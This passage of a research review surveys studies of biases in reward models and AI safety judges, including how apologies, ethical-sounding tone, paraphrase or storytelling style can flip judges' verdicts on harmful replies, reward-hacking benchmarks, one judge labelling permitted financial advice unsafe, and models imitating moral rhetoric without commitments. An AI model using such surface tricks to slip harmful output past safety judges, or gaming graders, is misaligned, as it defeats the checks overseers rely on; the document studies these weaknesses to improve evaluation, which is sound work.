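When λ is 1, movement along c no longer affects the score. If the direction for jargon overlapped with the direction for accurate content, the edit would remove credit for both. The researchers limit this risk by choosing a λ that reduces accuracy only slightly on other preference pairs.

### Correcting a bias without naming it

Counterfactual data augmentation works only on features that someone has thought to list. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents CROME, a method that instead starts with the qualities that should determine an answer's score. For each question, a language model lists a few such qualities, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one quality at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

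These rewrites can also change the style. In one example, the rewrite makes an answer about global warming both more accurate and longer. CROME therefore also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. One pair, about the themes of a Renaissance comedy, appears under a question about computer cables. Neither addresses that question, so the reward model is trained to score them equally whatever their style.

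If the aim is to make a reward model ignore jargon, a tie is a better target than a loss because it doesn't train the model to penalize jargon. Srivastava and colleagues report that CROME improves RewardBench scores by up to 5.3% on average and 12.4% on safety, but they don't measure jargon separately. The method also depends on the language model's list of qualities. If that list included "uses precise technical terms", CROME would train the reward model to reward those terms.

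Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use the prompt, rather than a list of qualities, to detect when a response has strayed from what the user wanted. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and treat the error as a sign of straying. Adding this signal to training raised one reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. The signal caused problems with safety, because a refusal can look more off-topic than a dangerous answer, so the researchers switch it off when it disagrees too strongly with the human label. Explanations of refusals would be hard to grade with any method that measures quality by closeness to the request.

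In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to discover reward models' biases by training a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, for example because the higher-scoring one "restates the original equation". To check an explanation, another model adds the cited behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Even after the explainer was trained on these results, fewer than half of its explanations passed both tests.

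He and colleagues identified six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. One, "polished prestige style", covers formal, refined or technical language that makes similar content seem more expert. Their example changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The new wording is more formal than technical, so the category doesn't isolate jargon. The discovery wasn't fully independent of earlier work, because the explainer had trained partly on the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, and its instructions gave "prestige language" as an example of a shortcut.

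He and colleagues then added the six biases to rejected responses and retrained the reward model, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. They used a second call to GPT-4o to check that the chosen response was still better in substance. Accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. In the benchmark's style category, the targeted data did no better than ordinary data for any of the three reward models they tested. More training of any kind may account for much of the improvement in how reward models handle style.

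### Newer reward models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the jargon test on graders released in 2026, and the seven graders in the original are well behind current ones. The closest evidence is about other features, such as length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. On school mathematics questions, an older model gave long answers higher scores, but several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length. Efforts to remove a preference for jargon could similarly lead models to penalise it too much.

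Fein and colleagues also found that putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave a higher score to the one stated without doubt. This complicates any test of jargon on safety arguments, which often have to be cautious. A fair test would have to state the plain and technical versions with equal confidence, which the first pair of release arguments in the first section does not do.

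## Safety judges and the tone of a reply

A *safety judge* is an AI judge that labels a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, or picks the safer of two replies. Researchers use safety judges to measure how often an attack gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request, and companies use them to stop harmful replies from reaching users. Some are general-purpose models that follow a rubric, and others are *guard models*, which developers fine-tuned for this task.

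A safety judge could easily use tone as a shortcut. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology is a fair sign of a safe reply. A judge that looked only for apologies could agree with human labels much of the time, but it would pass a harmful reply that opened with one.

### Apologies and longer wording

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from five model families for this shortcut. They used 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse. Trained annotators marked the safer reply in each pair. Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command R models.

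One alteration only added the same apology to the start of each reply. In another, Command R rewrote each reply to make it longer without adding information. In the tie test, a judge compared a reply with an altered copy of it and could answer A, B or "tie"; the right answer was always "tie". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the altered copy, minus the percentage in which it chose the original. In the win-rate test, the judge compared replies from two chatbots, and the researchers measured how many percentage points a chatbot's win rate changed when they altered all of its replies.

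| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win rate | Longer wording, tie test | Longer wording, win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −14 | −1 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −9 | −1 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 66% |
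| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −5 | 0 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −22 | −2 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −5 | −1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology in the tie test, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. The effect on win rates was much smaller, at 15 points or less. The replies in the tie test are otherwise identical, so even a tiny preference can decide the choice, like the small jargon bonus in the Bradley–Terry example. The win-rate test compares replies from different chatbots, where one is often clearly safer and an apology seldom outweighs that. The tie test is therefore good at detecting a preference, but the win-rate test better shows how much it matters in use.

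Fifteen points could still reverse many comparisons between chatbots. That is also far more than noise, since judging the same replies again changed win rates by at most 0.6 points. But the apology came with a refusal, so the altered replies contained a false claim as well as a polite opening, and the test can't separate their effects.

Longer wording barely affected the win rates, and in the tie test most judges that reacted to it marked it down. This contradicts the common belief that AI judges favor long answers, but earlier experiments often lengthened answers by adding content, which a judge may have good reason to reward. The judges' instructions also helped them here by including a worked example in which a reply and a wordier version of it counted as a tie. There was no such example for apologies.

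Less predictably, adding a made-up source lowered win rates by up to 8 points. Swapping the order of the two replies changed Claude 3 Haiku's win rates by 29 points, more than an apology changed any judge's.

Agreement with people was a poor guide to these weaknesses. Command R Plus resisted the apology best but had the joint lowest agreement, at 62%, possibly because it answered "tie" too readily. That would help it in the tie test and hurt it where people had picked a winner. The agreement figures also don't reflect the judges' ability alone, because the annotators had detailed training in what counts as safe and the judges had only short instructions.

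### Juries of several judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. One jury contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. A third contained Command R Plus, chosen for its resistance to the alterations, along with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen for their agreement with people and their opposite order biases.

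The smaller models agreed with people 62% to 69% of the time individually and 70% as a jury. The hand-picked jury was the least sensitive to the alterations and much steadier than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose its members using results from the same tests.

Voting cancels opposing preferences, such as those about order, but not preferences that most jurors share. Suppose that two of three jurors each mistakenly choose the apologetic copy in 60% of pairs, and the third always answers "tie". If the two make their mistakes independently, the jury chooses the apologetic copy in 36% of pairs. If they make them on the same pairs, the jury chooses it in 60%, which is no better than either of them alone.

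Judges on a jury may also disagree about what safety means. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess replies to two kinds of request. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha for whether English replies were safe was 0.60 for requests about violence and other overt harms, but −0.04 for requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most replies in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while other judges usually accepted them. Taking a majority vote would hide this disagreement without resolving it.

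They also had a model reword the advice replies in ten ways, including more formal, more cautious and more enthusiastic versions. GPT-4o-mini's safety labels for different versions of a reply matched 98.9% of the time, but alpha was only 0.13, because it called nearly everything safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched 77.9% of the time. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of the label changes may be random. A more enthusiastic endorsement of a financial decision may also really be less safe.

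### Ethical tone around an unchanged reply

Zhou and colleagues separated tone from claims more strictly by adding text around unchanged replies to audit the judge as a measuring instrument. Of their 600 replies, 300 complied with a harmful request and 300 refused one. Five of the nine added texts changed only the tone, with caution, ethical reflection or moralising, for example. The researchers added four of these to the harmful replies and one to the refusals.

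The eight judges included a keyword matcher for comparison and GPT-4o-mini under two rubrics. The others were DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. For each judge, Zhou and colleagues calculated a flip rate, the share of its correct verdicts that became wrong after they added the text.

GPT-4o-mini, under a general rubric, had a flip rate of 2.1% for text that added only tone, and Llama Guard 4 had a rate of 1.7%. Each rate is four to five times that judge's noise floor. The other language-model judges had rates of 0.6% or less. None of the nine texts, including those that made claims, changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's correct verdicts, which is within its noise floor of 1.5%.

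Ethical reflection had the largest effect of the five. It changed 4.8% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful replies, 3.6% of Llama Guard 4's and 2.7% of Qwen-Plus's. This is close to a test of ethical vocabulary, since the added text sounds conscientious but leaves all the harmful content in place. However, the judges only had to decide whether a reply contained harmful content, not rate the ethical reflection itself.

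### The effects that survived correction

Zhou and colleagues ran a McNemar test for each of the nine texts. To allow for the number of tests, they then applied *Holm's correction*, which multiplies the smallest of a judge's nine p-values by 9, the next smallest by 8, and so on. For example, ethical reflection changed 11 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, ten to "safe" and one to "unsafe":

p = 2 × (1 + 11) / 2^11 ≈ 0.012

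This was the judge's fourth smallest p-value, so the correction multiplies it by 6. The result is 0.070, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. These are the most important results for text that added only tone:

| Judge | Added tone | Changed to "unsafe" | Changed to "safe" | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ethical reflection | 5 | 14 | 0.445 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Ethical reflection | 1 | 10 | 0.070 |
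| Qwen-Plus | Ethical reflection | 1 | 8 | 0.312 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Moralising ending | 16 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Disclaimer | 10 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Imitation of reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Qwen-Plus | Lecture after a refusal | 0 | 9 | 0.035 |

After correction, no tone made any judge significantly more lenient towards harmful replies. The last four effects in the table remained significant, and all of them moved verdicts towards the benchmark's label. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama Guard 4 caught harmful replies they had previously missed, and Qwen-Plus stopped flagging some refusals. Their flip rates for these texts are zero because a flip rate counts only correct verdicts that become wrong.

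A correction like this is still a sign of dependence on tone, because the content didn't change and a judge that followed only content would have given the same verdict both times. Perhaps a disclaimer or a moralising ending signals danger to the judge. If so, cautious language could also lead it to mark harmless replies as unsafe, but the audit did not test this on ordinary harmless answers.

The evidence that adding ethical reflection to replies made GPT-4o-mini a less reliable judge is stronger than the evidence that it made the judge more lenient. Fourteen of its correct verdicts changed when the text was added, but none changed when it reread the same replies without that text. The difference remained significant after correction (p = 0.001). Rescoring the altered replies three times and taking the majority verdict only reduced the flip rate from 4.8% to 4.5%, so most of the changes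 were repeatable. But the test for a shift towards leniency failed because five verdicts became stricter.

Human annotators confirmed that 90 of 100 changed verdicts were errors by the judge. The other ten came from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. This check is limited because 51 of the 100 verdicts involved the keyword matcher, and one of the two annotators was an author of the study.

### What a rubric can correct

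Text that made a new claim had larger effects, changing up to 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. With a rubric limited to content, that figure fell to 1.7% on the same model. The improvement is surprising because the general rubric also included an instruction to grade content and not tone. The content-only rubric was both shorter and narrower, so it isn't clear which difference caused the improvement.

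The content-only rubric also reduced the effect of tone on verdicts. The flip rate fell from 4.8% to zero for ethical reflection and from 2.8% to zero for a disclaimer. On refusals, however, a lecturing ending changed 2.3% of correct verdicts, compared with 0.4% under the general rubric. That effect was not statistically significant after correction, but it is a reason to test a new rubric on harmless replies as well as harmful ones.

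Rewording a rubric can change a judge's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy that judges had to apply but left the records of AI agents' actions unchanged. Three annotators checked that each rewording kept the policy's meaning. After subtracting the noise floor, the rewordings changed 3.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, 3.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 7.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The effect on GPT-5.4-mini was not significant. The largest single effect, 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, came from changing the policy's sentence structure. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts.

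A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was reworded than when it was given the same policy again. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31% of its changes were on clear cases where the policy's meaning had stayed the same. But those changes may be random, since rewording did not increase the total number of changes.

Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". This real change had several times the effect of the cosmetic ones, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength. The judges were clearly using the policy, though they were also somewhat sensitive to its layout.

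In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested policies that conflict more sharply with what judges already treat as unsafe. They gave 13 judges user requests to label. The judges were about as accurate with an ordinary definition of safety in their instructions as with no definition. The researchers then tried new definitions. One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even a neutral mention of a sensitive topic unsafe. On requests in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the judges changed only about 5%.

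The judges seem to have understood the definitions. When Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort the same requests into categories 1 and 2, with the same definitions but no mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most judges also had little trouble with a definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included the Claude models, which misclassified 15% to 45% of the requests that were dangerous in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport.

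The word "unsafe" in the instructions had a large effect in this experiment because the judges had already learned a meaning for it in training, and the written definition only partly replaced that meaning. This may help explain why the content-only rubric worked so well, since telling a judge to ignore tone and look for harmful content does not conflict with the idea of harm it learned in training. Rewriting the rubric may help much less when a developer wants a judge to apply an unusual policy.

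A safety judge can misjudge a carefully worded reply for reasons other than its wording. For example, a judge that treats every mention of self-harm as dangerous will reject a sensible explanation of how to get help, whether the language is plain or technical. If the policy allows such explanations, the judge has misjudged the reply's content.

### A general fault or particular weaknesses

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest criticism of AI judges. It uses Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a reference model. The judge gave an overall preference and separate preferences on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models tested, the correlation with the overall score averaged 0.999 for style, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The pattern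 was similar for all four judges.

These correlations don't show that style caused the overall preference. A judge that prefers an answer for its content may also rate its style higher, especially when it gives both judgments in the same response. Most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could explain little of the difference between the models, however much weight the judge gave it. Questions with more dangerous requests might give a different result.

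Feuer and colleagues also altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the answers sarcastic reduced the model's score by 96%, and making them as concise as possible reduced it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced it by only 13%. The small penalty for errors is worrying, but the alterations aren't quite comparable, because the sarcasm was meant to be obnoxious and ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one point. None of the alterations made an answer less safe.

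Their benchmark results do show that a high preference score does not guarantee safety. One model scored 40.8 with the judge and 48.9 on a collection of safety tests, while another scored only 4.3 with the judge but 50.6 on safety. However, the judge's main task was to choose the better answer. A judge that weighs style heavily in that choice might still be accurate when asked only about safety.

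Safety judges also react to style, but not all in the same way. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe replies in other styles, and new human labels almost perfectly matched the original ones. When the replies were in a storytelling style, the HarmBench judge missed 18 of the harmful ones, up from 6, ShieldGemma missed 35, up from 25, and WildGuard missed 6, up from 1. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter, missing one harmful reply instead of two and wrongly flagging nine safe ones instead of six. Bullet points made little difference to any of the judges.

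In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that all six guard models they tested were sensitive to paraphrase. In one example, two polite refusals with much the same meaning scored 0.98 and 0.41 for safety. Flip rates reached 75% for replies that one model first rated clearly unsafe, but they aren't directly comparable with the much lower rates of Zhou and colleagues, because Pinneri and Louizos count a reply as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changes the label. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, a set of ten would produce at least one change 40% of the time. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some may have changed the meaning enough to justify a new label. For replies first rated clearly safe, the flip rate was below 1%.

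They reduced the problem by training each guard model to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. The average flip rate for the larger Llama Guard 3 model fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on a standard safety test rose slightly. Using the plain average of the paraphrases' scores as the training target worked less well. The models became more consistent partly by calling more replies safe, and their accuracy fell. The better method still did not help with some styles that were not in the training data, such as legal language. When the researchers rewrote replies in these styles, two of the larger models changed their labels more often on replies they had first rated as clearly safe.

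These results don't support the claim that safety judges in general put style above substance. Most of the judges in the audit by Zhou and colleagues hardly reacted to tone, and the others had weaknesses that differed from judge to judge. Weng and colleagues found much the same with policy wording. For any two judges, both changed their verdict in less than 20% of the cases in which at least one did. The difficulty of the cases alone does not easily explain weaknesses that overlap so little.

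Some weaknesses are more widely shared. Nine of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 judges favoured the apology, and three of the four judges in the study by Eiras and colleagues missed more harm when replies were written in a storytelling style. Whether a judge labels single replies or compares two probably matters too. When a judge labels one reply at a time, tone will change its verdict only if the reply was already close to the line between safe and unsafe. When it compares two equally safe replies, the choice is always close. A developer could therefore find that tone hardly affects a judge's labels for single replies but decides many of its choices between similar ones.

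The choice of judge can matter more than the tone of the reply. Before Zhou and colleagues added any text, all eight of their judges, including the crude keyword matcher, agreed on only 55.5% of the replies. Judges from the same company can also have different weaknesses. In the tie test, Cohere's Command R marked the apologetic copy down heavily, while Command R Plus treated the two copies as almost equal.

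## Judging moral reasoning

A judge of moral reasoning has to assess the quality of an argument, whereas a safety judge only has to decide whether a reply is harmful. The argument is often about a dilemma on which thoughtful people disagree, so there may be no correct verdict to check it against. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' term "facsimile problem" to describe how a model can imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. A grader that rewarded moral vocabulary would miss such imitation, and some scoring methods make this failure more likely than others.

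### Kohlberg's stages as a scoring scheme

One method uses a theory that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed in 1969. As *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) explains, Kohlberg held that moral reasoning becomes more abstract as people mature, moving from fear of punishment to universal principles. A person's stage depends on the reasons they give, not on what they choose. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz could save his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. Someone who says he shouldn't steal it because he would go to prison is at Stage 1, while someone who says he shouldn't because society depends on people obeying the law is at Stage 4.

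Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used the stages to ask whether language models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's, the trolley problem and one about whether a doctor should tell the truth. Each dilemma came with three kinds of prompt: a direct question, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. AI judges then sorted more than 600 responses into stages:

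| Stage | Main reason for acting | Model responses | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Personal gain | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Approval and relationships | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Law, authority and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Fairness, with laws as a social contract | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles such as justice | 31% | 5% |

The judges put 86% of the responses in the two highest stages, 5 and 6, where only about 20% of people fall. The exact shares are uncertain, because a breakdown by model in the same paper shows almost no responses below Stage 5. Neither the model nor the prompt made much difference. Average stages ranged from 5.00 to 6.00 across models, and only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the six dilemmas.

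Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that training on judgments of what is ethically appropriate has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. They accept that confirming this hypothesis would require evidence from inside the models.

### Similar stages but different choices

A model that gets nearly the same stage on every dilemma may still be reasoning about each one, contrary to Kasat and colleagues, because a stage is a broad category. "A life matters more than the chemist's profit" and "a patient has a right to know the truth" could both be Stage 5 or 6, although each responds to the facts of its own case. The models' choices also varied by dilemma. They almost always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, almost always followed it in the doctor dilemma, and were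 divided on the other two.

The paper also reports an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model, where 1 would mean perfect consistency across dilemmas. One of its charts contradicts this, showing a notably low value for DeepSeek-V3.1. The version of the statistic described in the appendix is also not affected by shifts that apply equally to all models, so it would have been the same even if the doctor dilemma had lowered every model's reasoning by a whole stage.

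A mismatch between reasons and choices would be stronger evidence of empty rhetoric. Some models gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that the researchers classed as Stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for two large reasoning models. Across all models, reasons and choices were still strongly associated (Cramér's V of 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1).

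A mismatch in stages between a response's reasoning and its choice doesn't establish a contradiction, because a choice has no stage of its own. One of the paper's charts treats rule-breaking as the expected choice for high-stage reasoning, but a doctor who tells the truth out of respect for the patient is following a rule for a high-stage reason. A response would be contradictory if it included the premise that life outweighs property but concluded that Heinz should let his wife die, unless it included some further reason. To find contradictions, someone would have to read each response and check whether its conclusion follows from its premises.

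### Judges that may listen for "dignity"

The 86% figure also depends on the AI judges, which may have responded to words such as "dignity" and "universal". The stage definitions make this more likely because they use such words. For example, a scoring guide in an *EMNLP* (2025) study of models as teachers defines Stage 6 by "justice and human dignity". Kasat and colleagues acknowledge a related circularity, since the highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say.

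The paper's vocabulary analysis doesn't settle whether the judges scored reasoning or vocabulary. For nearly all models, every response the judges placed in Stage 6 contained keywords typical of that stage. A judge that searched for keywords would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that followed the reasoning, because people who argue from universal principles tend to mention them. At Stage 5, the share of responses with the expected keywords ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the model, so the judges could assign that stage without those words.

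The researchers also found that models trained on human feedback used a wider range of terms about rights, dignity and fairness than Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming. They report that the coding model's stages were lower too, and treat this as support for their hypothesis. But its average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than GPT-4o's 5.22. Its narrower moral vocabulary evidently didn't prevent a high stage. This is some evidence that the judge wasn't merely counting moral words, though it comes from a single model.

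### What agreement between judges can rule out

Kasat and colleagues compared three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, and described their agreement as high because the average stages they assigned were close, at 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. But similar averages don't show that the judges agreed about individual responses. Two judges that each put half of the responses in Stage 5 and half in Stage 6 would both average 5.5, even if they disagreed about every response.

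*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had three AI judges sort moral reasoning into five categories, a similar task, and planned a better check of their agreement. It used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the judges' labels response by response and corrects for chance agreement, and set minimum values in advance. No judge labelled responses from its own model.

High agreement of this kind would make it unlikely that random error or one judge's quirks explain the results. It would not rule out a shared bias, which these three judges may well have, since developers trained them all on similar preferences. Kasat and colleagues concede that their judges may be matching patterns of high-stage rhetoric. They reply that inflated scores could not explain the consistency across dilemmas, and that comparing reasons with choices is less vulnerable to this problem because both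 come from the same response.

Neither reply is convincing. If the judges assigned stage 5 or 6 to any response that mentioned rights or dignity, and the models mentioned them in every dilemma, the average stage would be high and nearly the same across dilemmas. Scoring the justifications too high would also widen the gap between them and the models' choices.

A judge that agrees with people can still reward a way of speaking, perhaps because people like it too. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model using its own judgments of which of two moral arguments was better. The judge rated argument quality much as human annotators did, and the trained model adopted the way of speaking that the judge rewarded. The model also became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it was still sycophantic and sensitive to reframing.

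The human percentages in the table come from earlier research, not from these judges. A simple control would be to give the judges human answers to the same dilemmas. If they put about half of ordinary people's answers in Stage 4, a general tendency to score answers too high would probably not explain the models' high stages.

### A rewording test for moral stages

The most direct test would be a version of the earlier two-by-two audit, with the stage of the reasoning in place of its soundness. These two arguments about Heinz have the same Stage 4 reason:

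> Heinz shouldn't steal the drug. It's against the law, and society would fall apart if people broke the law whenever they had a good excuse.

> Heinz must not steal the drug. The law binds us universally, and the dignified order of our shared society depends on each citizen's obedience to it.

This argument has a Stage 6 reason in everyday words:

> Heinz should take the drug, whatever the law says. Anyone's life matters more than a shopkeeper's profit, and I'd say the same if I were the shopkeeper.

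A fourth version would state that reason in the language of universal principles and human dignity. Before the test, people who are trained in Kohlberg's scheme but don't know the test's purpose would have to confirm that the two versions of each argument give the same reason. A judge that scores reasons would put both versions of the first argument in Stage 4 and both versions of the second in Stage 6. If the judge being tested put the formal version of the first argument in Stage 5 or 6, the 86% figure would partly measure vocabulary.

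*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes a similar test for models that answer dilemmas. It calls the suspected fault a "vocabulary trap", in which incidental wording changes a model's verdict or substantive reasons even though the morally relevant content is the same. The test would use matched paraphrases, collect several answers to each, and independently check that the paraphrases are morally equivalent. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) does the opposite, changing a few words of a moral scenario to change its meaning a great deal. Its researchers expected such edits to change people's ratings more than models'. Judges of moral reasoning, like other graders, need to be tested both with edits that preserve meaning and with edits that change it.

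Even a perfect result would show only that the judges measure the reasons a model writes down. To test whether those reasons guide the model's choices, Kasat and colleagues suggest dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer conflicts with the logically correct action.

### Scores that count ethical concepts

Some scoring methods reward vocabulary by design. Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Ethics Benchmark*, calculate a Reasoning Quality Index for a model's moral explanations:

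RQI = α × Sim + β × P_key + γ × Coh

Sim is the similarity between the model's explanation and a set of sample explanations. Software calculates it from numerical representations of the sentences. P_key is the proportion of expected reasoning elements that are present, and Coh measures internal coherence. The weights are α, β and γ. The method also uses "pattern-based detection of specific ethical concepts".

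Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 0.4 for similarity, 0.4 for expected elements and 0.2 for coherence. An explanation with a similarity of 0.7, half of the expected elements and a coherence of 0.8 scores 0.64. The writer then adds one sentence: "We must also weigh autonomy, fairness and the consequences for all stakeholders." If the software counts these phrases as the missing elements and the other two values stay the same, the score rises to 0.84, even though the new sentence doesn't specify whose autonomy is at stake or what the consequences would be.

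Similarity to a sample answer also depends partly on wording, not only on substance. Zhu and Lazar, who use the same kind of measure to compare grading criteria, note that it is sensitive to wording and sentence structure, so they standardise the opening words of each criterion and have a language model check the matches. Jiao and colleagues recognise that models can produce plausible but inaccurate reasoning, but they report no test of whether naming a concept without using it raises the score.

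### Checking an argument item by item

*MoReBench* uses more specific criteria. Its researchers recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote 20 to 49 criteria for each dilemma and weighted each one from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed every rubric. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is in effect the weighted share of criteria that the response handles correctly, by meeting the positive ones and avoiding the negative ones.

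In one dilemma, a Himalayan expedition has to decide whether to continue after its most reliable climber shows signs of altitude sickness. One criterion, weighted +3, is that the response considers whether the climber's illness signals danger for the others. Mentioning dignity or duty doesn't satisfy this criterion. Another criterion, weighted −3, penalises any claim that one option is universally correct.

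Other criteria are easier to meet with a stock phrase. The same rubric gives a response +2 for stating that the implications of each option must be considered, which a model can do without considering them. Longer responses also have more chances to meet a criterion, so the benchmark reports a second score that adjusts for length. This adjustment discourages padding but not short, empty phrases.

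Specific criteria can keep a judge from rewarding ethical vocabulary alone, as a case about a chess academy shows. Students rely on an AI tutor, and their coaches worry that they have stopped learning to think for themselves. One criterion asks whether the response recognises that this reliance would hurt the students in tournaments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned fairness, equity, deontology and utilitarianism, but the judge marked the criterion as not met because the reasoning never made that connection.

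A model's score can depend heavily on the method used to judge it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.7 out of 100 on the reasoning index of Jiao and colleagues, but satisfied only 26.9% of MoReBench's criteria for logical process. The two tests used different dilemmas, and MoReBench graded a summary of the model's thinking instead of its final answer, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from wording. Across 14 models, the MoReBench average was 47.9% for logical process and 81.1% for avoiding harmful recommendations.

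MoReBench also tested whether its scores reflect the quality of reasoning. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality, each about 500 words. They were instructed to use "more sophisticated vocabulary" in the medium version but keep the reasoning fairly superficial. Scores differed significantly by quality level. Two sets of high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55).

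This is encouraging, because advanced vocabulary alone should not separate the high versions from the medium ones. But the experts changed many things at once, including how many people's perspectives each argument considered. The test also can't show how much vocabulary helped a medium argument, because measuring that would require a plain version of the same argument.

The judge, GPT-oss-120b, also makes mistakes. The researchers compared its yes-or-no answers with an expert's using F1, which penalizes both missed and mistaken "yes" answers. In its worst category, the judge scored 76.3 out of 100. GPT-5 scored only slightly better, at 77.5, and cost about 80 times as much.

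### The case that models reason better than this

Zhu and Lazar argue that MoReBench underestimates models because its rubrics are too narrow and an open-ended answer can't include everything a model knows. They had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. MoReBench's judge then checked whether each model's rubric contained the points in the human one.

On 100 dilemmas, rubrics written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the human content. The same models' ordinary answers scored 68.2 to 71.9. Rubrics written by four small models captured nearly as much, 81.2% to 86.2%, although those models' answers scored below 60.

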